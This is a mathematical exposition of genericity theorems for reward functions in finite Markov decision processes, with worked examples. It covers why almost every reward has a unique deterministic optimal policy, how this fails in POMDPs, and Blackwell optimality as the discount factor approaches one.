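# Genericity results for reward functions in finite Markov decision processes

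## Rewards as points in a space, and what "almost all" can mean

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the process is in one of several states, an agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the process moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs for problems such as stock control and maintenance, and MDPs are the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and it is the part of the model that specifies the agent's goal.

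A genericity result is a theorem that holds for every object of some kind outside a negligible set of exceptions. For example, almost every square matrix has an inverse. The exceptions are matrices whose determinant is exactly zero, and an arbitrarily small change to their entries can make it nonzero. Several theorems about finite MDPs have the same form. One says that almost every reward function has exactly one optimal policy, and that this policy never randomises. Such theorems matter for the analysis of learning algorithms, for attempts to infer goals from behaviour, and for arguments about AI risk. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses results of this kind to reason about optimal agents whose reward function is not known in advance.

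These theorems have a definite meaning only once we specify the space of rewards and the sense in which the exceptions are few.

### Value as a dot product

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Some papers also let the reward depend on the next state, including *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026), which then averages over the next state to get a function of state and action alone. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it never randomises.

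Discounting shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The return of a run is the discounted total $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, and the value of a policy from a starting state is its expected return. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every starting state.

The useful object for what follows is the visit distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure. Fix a policy and a start, and for each state-action pair add up the discounted probabilities of finding the agent there:

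$$d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Despite the name, the entries do not sum to one. They sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, because at each step the agent is somewhere and does something. The lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* derive the identity on which everything else rests:

$$V^\pi=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,R(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi\cdot R.$$

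The first equality expands the expected reward at each step into a weighted sum over state-action pairs. The second swaps the order of summation, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and the weights $\gamma^t$ have a finite sum. The result is linear in $R$, because $d^\pi$ depends on the environment, the policy and the discount factor but not on the reward.

Listing the numbers $R(s,a)$ in a fixed order turns the reward function into a vector in $\mathbb{R}^n$, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs. For example, an MDP with ten states and four actions in each has a 40-dimensional space of rewards, and every reward function for it is a point in that space.

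*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states the standard fact that the visit distributions of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that is the convex hull of the finitely many points that come from deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for $R$ then means maximising a linear function over this polytope, and such a function always reaches its maximum at a corner. Including policies that depend on the whole history does not enlarge the polytope, because RL Theory shows that for any such policy and any start, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same visit distribution.

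Two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value under every reward. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this to merge such policies into a single point in MDPs with fixed-length episodes, and *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the visit distribution, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of an MDP. However, a visit distribution depends on where the agent starts. From a single start, a policy may never reach some states, so it could choose bad actions there without lowering its value. The definition of optimality above rules this out, since Turner and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal exactly when its visit distribution is optimal from every state.

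### An example with three numbers

One example is an MDP with two states, 0 and 1. In state 0 the agent can stay, which earns $a$ and leaves it in state 0, or go, which earns $b$ and moves it to state 1. State 1 has one action, which earns $c$ and leads back to state 1. An agent that always stays earns $a$ at every step, while one that goes immediately earns $b$ once and then $c$ at every later step.

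There are three state-action pairs, so a reward is a point $(a,b,c)$ in ordinary three-dimensional space. Starting from state 0, the two deterministic policies have visit distributions

$$d^{\text{stay}}=\Big(\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma},\,0,\,0\Big),\qquad d^{\text{go}}=\Big(0,\,1,\,\tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

and the dot products with $(a,b,c)$ are $a/(1-\gamma)$ and $b+\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. Setting these equal and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the condition for a tie:

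$$a=(1-\gamma)b+\gamma c.$$

For a fixed discount factor this is the equation of a plane through the origin. It is convenient to have a number for how far a reward is from a tie, so define the normalised gap

$$g=a-(1-\gamma)b-\gamma c.$$

Staying is strictly better when $g>0$, going is strictly better when $g<0$, and the true difference in value is $g/(1-\gamma)$. Below are the results for some sample rewards at $\gamma=0.9$.

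| Reward $(a,b,c)$ | Value of staying | Value of going | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The second row is a tie only because $\gamma$ is exactly 0.9. If the discount factor rises to 0.95, the plane tilts, $g$ becomes −0.05, and going is better. The last row is a tie at every discount factor because a constant reward makes all policies equally good.

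An agent may also randomise, going with probability $p$ each time it is in state 0. Its visit distribution then lies on the line segment from $d^{\text{stay}}$ to $d^{\text{go}}$, a fraction $p/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$ of the way along. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=1/2$ this fraction is about 91%, because the agent has a new chance to leave at every step and so soon does. If the reward function lies on the tie plane, every point of the segment is equally good and the MDP has infinitely many optimal policies; otherwise, one endpoint is strictly best.

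The plane cuts the space of rewards into two open half-spaces, one for each deterministic policy. Larger MDPs have more policies and more cuts, but two policies with different visit distributions $d$ and $d'$ still have equal value exactly when $(d-d')\cdot R=0$. This equation defines a hyperplane, the analogue of a plane in $\mathbb{R}^n$. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) steps across the boundaries between the resulting regions to list the policies that are best for some reward. Ties for the best policy occur only on these boundaries. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that the rewards for which a deterministic policy is optimal are the closure of those for which it is uniquely optimal. The proof adds a small $\varepsilon$ to the reward of every action the policy takes, which makes the policy uniquely optimal. In the example, adding $\varepsilon$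 to $a$ turns $g=0$ into $g=\varepsilon$.

Gaps can be measured in more than one way. Lee compares actions rather than whole policies, defining the gap as the loss from taking the best non-optimal action once and behaving optimally afterwards. When staying is best, going by mistake is irreversible, so the loss is $g/(1-\gamma)$. When going is best, staying once by mistake delays departure by one step, so the loss is $|g|$.

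The choice of reward space also matters. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states alone. In the example, that forces $a=b$, since both are now the reward for being in state 0, and the tie condition becomes $a=c$. The rewards with $a=b$ form a plane, a negligible part of the three-dimensional space, so a theorem about almost all $(a,b,c)$ could fail for every one of them. It doesn't in this example, but it does if the agent has a second copy of the action "stay" with the same effect. When rewards are attached to states, the two copies tie under every reward, so there are at least two optimal policies whenever staying is optimal. When rewards are attached to state-action pairs, the copy has its own coordinate, and the two tie only if their coordinates are equal. RL Theory uses duplicated actions, with duplicated rewards, to show that ties can be extremely common.

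### Two ways for a set to be negligible

One notion of a small set comes from measure theory. A set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ is null, or has Lebesgue measure zero, if for every $\varepsilon>0$ we can cover it with a sequence of boxes (intervals when $n=1$) whose total volume is below $\varepsilon$. Single points are null. So is any countable union of null sets, because we can cover the first set with boxes of total volume below $\varepsilon/2$, the second with boxes of total volume below $\varepsilon/4$, and so on.

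A probability distribution on $\mathbb{R}^n$ has a density if there is a function $f\ge 0$ whose integral over any set is the probability of that set. Normal and uniform distributions are examples. The integral of any function over a null set is zero, so every distribution with a density gives every null set probability zero. For example, a tie has probability zero when $(a, b, c)$ is drawn uniformly from the unit cube. A distribution without a density can give a null set positive probability. If three fair coin tosses set $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0 or 1, a tie has probability 1/4, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are ties.

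The second notion, which René Baire introduced in 1899, is topological. A set is nowhere dense if its closure contains no open ball. Equivalently, every ball contains a smaller ball that misses the set entirely, and Oxtoby (1971), in *Measure and Category*, describes such sets as "full of holes". A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The rational numbers are dense in the line but still meagre, because they are a countable union of points. The notion is useful because, by Baire's theorem, the complement of a meagre set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ is always dense, so no ball is meagre, just as no ball is null.

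A set can be negligible under one notion while its complement is negligible under the other. List the rational numbers as $q_1,q_2,\dots$ and centre an open interval of length $\varepsilon/2^i$ on each $q_i$. The union of these intervals is open and dense, and its total length is at most $\varepsilon$. The points of $[0,1]$ outside the union form a nowhere dense set, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$, a number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ lands in that set with probability at least 0.99. Oxtoby splits the whole line into a null set and a meagre set by repeating the construction with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to 0.

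This also happens in dynamical systems, and Hunt, Sauer and Yorke collect examples in *Prevalence*. One is a family of maps of the circle in which the parameters that give a stable periodic orbit form an open dense set, whose measure shrinks towards zero as the nonlinear term does. Proving that a property is "generic" in Baire's sense therefore doesn't show that it is probable.

Hyperplanes cause no such trouble. Take $H=\{R : v\cdot R=k\}$ with $v\neq 0$.

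1. $H$ is nowhere dense. It is closed, because $v\cdot R$ is continuous in $R$. It contains no ball, because moving from a point of $H$ by any small multiple $\varepsilon v$ changes $v\cdot R$ by $\varepsilon|v|^2$, which is not zero.
2. $H$ is null. Rotate the axes so that $v$ points along the first one, and $H$ becomes the set of points with a fixed first coordinate. Inside a cube of side $L$, a slab of thickness $\delta$ and volume $\delta L^{n-1}$ covers it, and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. Countably many cubes fill the space.

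Turner and colleagues give a different proof that a hyperplane has Lebesgue measure zero. A hyperplane is convex and has no interior, and any convex set without interior has measure zero.

Finite unions preserve both properties. For null sets, this is a special case of the countable rule. For nowhere dense sets, any ball contains a smaller ball that misses the first set, which contains a still smaller ball that misses the second, and so on to the end of the list. A countable union of nowhere dense sets need not be nowhere dense. For example, there are countably many planes $a=q$ with $q$ rational, and their union is null and meagre but also dense, so it contains points arbitrarily close to every reward.

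When the exceptions to a theorem lie in a finite union of hyperplanes, the rewards outside those hyperplanes have probability one under any distribution with a density. They are also dense, so an arbitrarily small change to an exceptional reward is enough to reach one of them. Finally, they form an open set, so each has a neighborhood that contains no exceptions. That neighborhood can be very small, as it is for a reward with $g=10^{-9}$, which is very nearly a tie.

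The restriction to finite MDPs matters because an infinite set of states can lead to an infinite-dimensional space of rewards, where Lebesgue measure has no sensible analogue. Hunt and colleagues devised a substitute for such spaces, called prevalence, which agrees with "outside a null set" in $\mathbb{R}^n$. Prevalence can still conflict with category in principle, but *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* (2008) finds that, to its author's knowledge, the genericity results for partial differential equations also hold in the measure-based sense.

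### All, almost all, and most

Every reward function in a finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. This includes the zero reward, constant rewards and rewards on the tie plane.

"Exactly one policy is optimal" is a weaker claim. In the example, it fails for rewards with $g=0$ but holds for almost all rewards. Every distribution with a density gives the plane $g=0$ probability zero, so we don't need to choose a particular one. However, the claim gives no information about a specific reward chosen in advance, or about rewards drawn from a distribution that favours round numbers.

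A claim about a majority of reward functions is much more sensitive to how they are weighted than a claim about almost all of them. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent standard normal variables, with $\gamma=0.9$. By symmetry, staying is optimal with probability 1/2. Raising the mean of $a$ from 0 to 1 increases this probability to about 77%, while the probability of a tie remains zero. Turner and colleagues avoid fixing a single distribution by counting over the permutations of a reward among the states, but that is also a choice of weights, and they note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

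For any one discount factor, almost every reward in the example is free of ties, but it is not true that almost every reward is free of ties at all discount factors. As $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1, $(1-\gamma)b+\gamma c$ takes every value between $b$ and $c$, so any reward with $a$ strictly between them has a tie at some $\gamma$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent draws from the same density, this happens with probability one third. Each tie plane is null, but there are uncountably many of them, and together they fill a solid region.

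The genericity theorems for MDPs therefore address several different questions. One is how many optimal policies a typical reward has when the environment and discount factor are fixed. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies much the same question for agents that maximise long-run reward per step, and there too the rewards with non-unique optimal actions lie in a union of hyperplanes. A second question is what happens to the optimal policies as the discount factor approaches one, and whether they agree with those that maximise the long-run average. A third is which rewards could have produced an observed behaviour. One can also vary the transition probabilities instead of the reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) does this and proves that the optimal policy is unique in all environments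 outside a set of measure zero. Finally, one can ask which of two competing actions is optimal for more rewards, which requires a rule for counting rewards.

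## Why almost every reward has one optimal policy, and a deterministic one

Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Almost every reward has only one optimal policy, which must therefore be deterministic. In what follows, the environment and discount factor stay fixed, and only the reward varies.

### Existence, for every reward

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible from then on. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

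$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The right-hand side turns any guess for $Q^*$ into a new guess, and applying it to two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. Repeating this step therefore converges to the equation's only solution. There are finitely many actions, so at least one attains the maximum in each state. A policy that picks one such action in every state is deterministic, and it is optimal from every starting state.

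This argument doesn't count the optimal policies, since more than one action may attain the maximum.

### Uniqueness, for almost every reward

Suppose that rewards depend on the state and the action, and take two different deterministic policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. They choose different actions in some state $s$. Start the agent there, and write $d^{\pi,s}$ for the visit distribution of $\pi$ from $s$. Its entry for the pair $(s,\pi(s))$ is at least 1, because $\pi$ takes that action immediately. The same entry of $d^{\pi',s}$ is 0, because $\pi'$ never takes that action in $s$. The two vectors are therefore different. If both policies are optimal, they have the same value from $s$, so

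$$(d^{\pi,s}-d^{\pi',s})\cdot R=0.$$

This is the equation of a hyperplane. Every reward in the tie set lies on such a hyperplane for at least one pair of policies, and there are finitely many pairs. For example, an MDP with ten states and four actions in each has $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies and about 550 billion pairs. A finite union of hyperplanes is null and nowhere dense, so for a fixed discount factor, almost every reward has exactly one deterministic optimal policy, in the sense of both measure and category.

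The tie set is usually smaller than the union. Consider an MDP with one state and three actions, which earn $x$, $y$ and $z$ and lead back to the same state. The reward $(1,1,2)$ lies on the plane $x=y$ but is not in the tie set, because only the third action is optimal. The tie set consists of three half-planes that meet along the line $x=y=z$. In general, the tie set is closed, because the condition that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both optimal is equivalent to a finite list of equations and non-strict inequalities in $R$.

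Turner and colleagues prove the result for vectors rather than policies. In Lemma E.7, they show that if $x$ and $x'$ are distinct vectors and the reward vector $r$ is drawn from any distribution with a density, then $x\cdot r=x'\cdot r$ has probability zero. The solutions form a hyperplane, which has measure zero by the convexity argument in the previous section. That argument starts from the fact that a hyperplane has no interior. A hyperplane is also closed, so having no interior makes it nowhere dense, and the same proof therefore shows that it is "negligible" in both senses.

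Corollary E.8 extends the lemma to any finite set of vectors. With probability one, exactly one member of the set maximises $x\cdot r$, because a tie for the maximum would require one of finitely many pairs to satisfy the equation in Lemma E.7.

Turner and colleagues use the corollary to show that even a reward with many optimal visit distributions has at least one that is uniquely optimal for some reward nearby. Suppose several visit distributions tie for best at a reward $r$. Each has strictly higher value than the rest, and by continuity this remains true throughout a small ball around $r$. By the corollary, almost every reward in the ball has a unique best visit distribution, which must be one of those that tied at $r$. We can therefore discard every visit distribution that is never uniquely optimal when computing optimal values.

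### Why the optimal policy does not randomise

An optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_a Q^*(s,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an average, which can equal the maximum only if every number with positive weight equals the maximum. So a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $Q^*$. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) defines optimal policies this way.

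If an optimal policy randomises between two actions in some state, both actions maximise $Q^*$, so always taking either one in that state is also optimal. This gives at least two deterministic optimal policies, so the reward lies in the tie set. No randomised policy is therefore optimal for a reward outside the tie set. This also holds for policies that depend on history, because only one action is optimal after any history that can occur.

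Randomised policies fill in the edges, faces and interior of the polytope of visit distributions. Müller and Montúfar (2021) remark in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that a linear function can reach its maximum on a whole face of a polytope, but a generic one does not.

The result applies only to exactly optimal policies. In the three-number example with reward $(1,0,1)$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always staying earns 10. An agent that leaves with probability 1/2 at each step earns about 9.09, while one that leaves with probability 0.001 earns about 9.99. The second agent randomises and loses only about 0.01, so a policy can be nearly optimal without being deterministic, even when the only optimal policy is deterministic.

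### What exactly is unique

The proof above used rewards on state-action pairs and compared policies from every start. Other choices give weaker conclusions:

| Reward depends on | Value measured from | Unique for almost every reward |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | Every state | The policy |
| State only | Every state | The policy, up to swapping actions with identical transitions |
| State and action | One start | The action in each state that the optimal policy can reach |
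| State only | One start | The visit distribution over states |

For a given start and a linear family of rewards, such as those that depend on the state alone, any two policies tie either under every reward in the family or under almost none, which explains the whole table. They tie under every reward if $d-d'$ is perpendicular to every reward in the family. Otherwise, the rewards under which they tie form a hyperplane within the family, and so a set of measure zero.

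With state rewards, permanent ties come from actions with identical transition probabilities, which Turner and colleagues call equivalent. These ties can be very common. One environment in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) has 16 deterministic policies but only two visit distributions from a given start, because both actions do the same thing in three of its four states. Every state reward there therefore has at least eight optimal policies.

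Lemma F.106 of Turner's thesis shows that nothing else ties generically. For almost every state reward, exactly one visit distribution is optimal from each state. Corollary E.8 gives this immediately, but Turner's proof takes a longer route that also locates the ties. Suppose two visit distributions are optimal from the same start. Then in some state $s$ that the agent can reach, two actions $a$ and $a'$ with different transition probabilities are both optimal. Both earn $R(s)$ immediately, so their next states must be equally valuable on average:

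$$\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a')\big]\,V^*(s')=0,$$

where $V^*(s')$ is the optimal value from $s'$. Take an optimal policy $\pi$ and write $V^*(s')=f^{\pi,s'}\cdot R$, where the vector $f^{\pi,s'}$ lists the discounted visits to each state from $s'$. The condition becomes $w\cdot R=0$, with

$$w=\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a')\big]\,f^{\pi,s'}.$$

This is a hyperplane unless $w=0$. The reward for a state is its value minus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the values produced by the vectors $f^{\pi,s'}$ determine the reward, and the vectors are therefore linearly independent. The two actions have different transitions, so the coefficients in the sum are not all zero, and hence $w \neq 0$. There are finitely many choices of $\pi$, $s$, $a$ and $a'$, so there are finitely many hyperplanes.

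Fixing a single start state creates another kind of permanent tie. If the agent in the three-number example starts in state 1, it never reaches state 0, so the choice there makes no difference and both policies earn $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the reward is. More generally, Turner proves that in any deterministic environment with more than one action, each start state has fewer visit distributions than there are policies. This is because either some policy enters a loop before visiting every state, or two actions have the same effect.

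The optimal policy is also unique for almost all rewards that depend on the next state as well as the state and action. Averaging over the next state turns such a reward into a function $R(s,a)$ with the same optimal policies. This averaging is a linear map onto the space of all functions $R(s,a)$, so the preimage of a hyperplane is also a hyperplane.

### What openness adds

If the tie set were null but dense, like the planes $a=q$ with $q$ rational, an estimate of the reward with any margin of error, however small, could never rule out a tie. The actual tie set is closed, so a reward outside it has a neighbourhood without ties. The optimal policy is the same throughout that neighbourhood, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on the gap. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference, over all states, between the $Q^*$ values of the best action and the next best. Xu proves the standard bound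 that changing each entry of the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each entry of $Q^*$ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The difference between two actions then changes by at most twice that amount, so the optimal policy stays the same whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{(1-\gamma)\Delta}{2}.$$

For the reward $(1,0,1)$ at $\gamma=0.9$, the gap is $\Delta=1$ and the bound is 0.05. The bound cannot be improved here, because lowering $a$ by 0.05 and raising $b$ and $c$ by 0.05 gives an exact tie. For $(0,5,0)$, where going is best, the gap is 0.5 and the bound is only 0.025, although creating a tie takes a change of 0.25 in every entry. The bound is valid, but it can be too small by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

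Xu also treats infinite state and action spaces, provided they are compact. In that setting, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if the optimal action is unique throughout a neighbourhood of that reward. In a finite MDP, uniqueness at one reward already guarantees uniqueness nearby. A deterministic policy cannot change gradually when there are finitely many actions, so continuity means that it stays the same for nearby rewards.

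At a tie, however, any rule that selects one deterministic optimal policy for each reward jumps. Xu proves this by raising $Q^*$ by $\varepsilon$ at a tied action that the rule didn't select, then using Bellman's equation to find the reward that produces the new values. Each entry of this reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. In the three-number example, if the rule selects staying at the tie $(0.9,0,1)$, the construction gives the reward $(0.9-0.9\varepsilon,\;\varepsilon,\;1)$, for which $g=-\varepsilon$ and going is the only optimal policy.

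Randomising evenly among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If $m$ actions tie, a small change in reward can make one of them uniquely optimal, which raises its probability from $1/m$ to 1, a jump of at least 1/2. Xu shows that adding an entropy bonus restores continuity but makes the policy more random.

The optimal value is continuous in the reward. In the example it is the larger of $10a$ and $b+9c$, so it has a kink at the tie plane. Turner notes that in any finite MDP the optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward.

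*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) illustrates the same behaviour with a reward of $cx$ at position $x$. The agent should go right for every positive $c$ and left for every negative $c$, so the optimal policy changes only at $c=0$.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Both theorems assume that the agent knows which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation, which several states may produce. A memoryless policy chooses an action, or a probability for each action, based only on the current observation.

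The best memoryless policy may have to randomise when the agent cannot tell some states apart. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which two cells look the same to the agent. If the agent always makes the same move in both, it loops forever without reaching the reward. It does better by choosing randomly between east and west.

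A smaller example, adapted from another of theirs, allows an exact calculation. It has three states, 0, 1 and 2, which all look alike, and two actions, A and B.

- In state 0, A leads to state 1 and B leaves the agent in state 0.
- In state 1, B leads to state 2 and A leads back to state 0.
- In state 2, either action earns 1 and leads back to state 0.

All other rewards are zero. A memoryless agent can only choose A with some fixed probability $x$ at every step. Solving the equations for the values of the three states gives its value from state 0:

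$$V(x)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma^2x(1-x)}{1+\gamma x+\gamma^2x(1-x)}.$$

Both deterministic policies earn nothing, because an agent that always takes A alternates between states 0 and 1, and one that always takes B never leaves state 0. The best probability of taking A is $x=(\sqrt{1+\gamma}-1)/\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.42, and the value is about 1.25. Montúfar and colleagues solve the version that maximizes long-run average reward per step, where the best probability is 0.4142 and the agent earns 0.1464 per step.

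The need for randomness survives small changes to the reward. Changing each of the reward's six entries, one for each state and action, by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the value of every policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)=10\varepsilon$. The deterministic policies then have value at most $10\varepsilon$, while choosing A with probability 0.42 has value at least about $1.25-10\varepsilon$, so the best memoryless policy still randomises for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.06. The set of rewards that require randomness therefore contains a ball, so it is neither null nor nowhere dense, and the determinism theorem fails for memoryless policies in POMDPs.

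If the agent could see the state, the same reward would be one of the usual exceptions to uniqueness, because the two actions tie in state 2 and an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them would break the tie.

Müller and Montúfar show that if we vary the action probabilities in only one state of a fully observed MDP, the value is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most one in those probabilities. As probability shifts from one action to another, such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so one of the two actions is always at least as good as any mixture of them. When an observation is compatible with $k$ states, the degree can be as high as $k$. In the example, $x$ appears squared, and the value rises and then falls.

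With partial observability, the value is still a linear function of the visit distribution, but *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) describes the possible visit distributions by polynomial constraints as well as linear ones. For example, a memoryless agent that sees nothing must use the same action probabilities in every state. With two actions, its possible visit distributions form a curve whose endpoints come from the deterministic policies. A linear function can easily be largest between those endpoints, where the policies are stochastic.

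A weaker form of uniqueness still holds. For a fixed start, almost every reward has one best visit distribution among those of memoryless policies, even when the policy that produces it randomises. The highest value that any memoryless policy achieves is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so it is convex in the reward. Every convex function on $\mathbb{R}^n$ is differentiable almost everywhere, and this one is differentiable at a reward exactly when a single visit distribution is best there.

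However, a small change in reward can alter the best policy. If action A earns an extra 0.01 in every state, the best probability of choosing it rises from 0.420 to about 0.432. In a fully observed MDP, such a change would either leave the optimal policy unchanged or switch it to another deterministic policy.

Montúfar and colleagues bound how much randomness the agent needs. If $u$ of the observations are compatible with more than one state and the agent has $m$ actions, some best memoryless policy gives positive probability to at most $u(m-1)$ more observation-action pairs than a deterministic policy does. This bound is tight, and it is zero when the agent sees the state. In the version of the example with four actions and a longer chain of states, the best policy uses all four actions, with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.27.

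Memory can remove the need for randomness. In the three-state example, an agent that knows it starts in state 0 can count its steps and repeatedly take A, then B, then either action. Its discounted return is about 2.99 at $\gamma=0.9$, more than twice that of the best memoryless policy.

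## Optimal policies as the discount factor approaches one

The uniqueness theorem for optimal policies applies to one discount factor at a time, but many problems have no natural discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that people often introduce one only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. Two other criteria, based on long-run performance, don't require choosing a discount factor.

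### Average and Blackwell optimality

The long-run average reward of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy is average-optimal if no other policy has a higher long-run average reward from any starting state. Rewards received over any finite stretch of time don't affect this average. David Blackwell introduced a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some $\gamma_0<1$ such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor in $[\gamma_0, 1)$.

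In the three-number example, always staying has the long-run average $a$, and going immediately has the average $c$. The policy with the larger number is average-optimal, and if $a=c$ both are. For Blackwell optimality we need the sign of the normalised gap when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so it helps to rewrite the gap as

$$g=(a-c)+(1-\gamma)(c-b).$$

If $a\neq c$, the first term dominates near $\gamma=1$, and the policy with the higher average reward is better. If $a=c$, only the second term is left, and staying is better exactly when $b<c$. For the reward $(1,0,1)$, both policies are average-optimal, but going gives up one unit of reward along the way, so only staying is Blackwell-optimal.

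A similar comparison works in every finite MDP. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of a policy has the expansion

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s)=\frac{\rho^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}+u^\pi(s)+\text{terms that vanish}.$$

The bias $u^\pi(s)$ of the policy is the total reward, above or below the average, that the agent collects before it settles down. For the policy of going, the average is $c$ and the bias from state 0 is $b-c$. Multiplying the expansion by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 leaves only the average, so every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal. The converse fails for the reward $(1,0,1)$.

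### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists

Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP, the optimal policy stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a proof that uses only basic algebra.

1. For a fixed deterministic policy, Bellman's equation is a system of linear equations, with one equation and one unknown for each state. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants. The entries of these determinants are polynomials in $\gamma$, so $V^\pi_\gamma(s)$ is a rational function of $\gamma$, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.
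2. The difference $V^\pi_\gamma(s)-V^{\pi'}_\gamma(s)$ between two policies is then also a rational function. It is either zero for all $\gamma$ or zero at only finitely many points.
3. There are finitely many deterministic policies and starting states. Collect the zeros of all the differences that are not identically zero, and let $\bar\gamma<1$ be the largest (or 0 if there are none).
4. Take any policy that is optimal at some discount factor above $\bar\gamma$. Its advantage over each rival is continuous in $\gamma$ and cannot change sign without passing through zero, which it does not do between $\bar\gamma$ and 1. The policy therefore stays optimal all the way up to 1.

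This argument places no condition on the reward, so existence has no exceptions.

Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that finitely many "irregular" discount factors divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, and that the set of optimal policies is constant inside each piece. The optimal value is continuous throughout the interval, even where the optimal policy changes.

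In the three-number example, the optimal policy switches at most once because $g$ is linear in $\gamma$, but larger MDPs can have many switches. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct one in which the agent chooses once, between an action that gives a reward of 1 immediately and an action that gives rewards $r_0,r_1,\dots,r_{N-1}$ over $N$ steps, and receives no reward after that. The second action is worth $\sum_t r_t\gamma^t$, and suitable rewards make this polynomial cross 1 at any $N-1$ given discount factors. The better action changes at each crossing, so an agent could have the same optimal policy at 0.5 and 0.99 but a different one at 0.9.

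These rewards are not exceptional, because the set of rewards with a given number of switches contains an open ball. At each crossing the polynomial passes from one side of 1 to the other, so a small change in the payments moves the crossing slightly without removing it.

### When two policies are both Blackwell-optimal

Suppose that two different deterministic policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both Blackwell-optimal for a reward $R$. Their values agree from every start when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The difference between the values is then a rational function with infinitely many zeros, so it must be zero everywhere:

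$$\big(d^{\pi,s}_\gamma-d^{\pi',s}_\gamma\big)\cdot R=0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \gamma\in[0,1).$$

Here $d^{\pi,s}_\gamma$ is the visit distribution of $\pi$ from $s$ at discount factor $\gamma$. For a given pair of policies, the rewards that satisfy all these equations form a subspace. This subspace is proper because the two visit distributions differ from some start state, as in the fixed-discount proof. There are finitely many pairs, so all Blackwell ties lie in a finite union of proper subspaces, which is null and nowhere dense. Almost every reward therefore has exactly one Blackwell-optimal policy, which is deterministic for the same reason as at a fixed discount factor.

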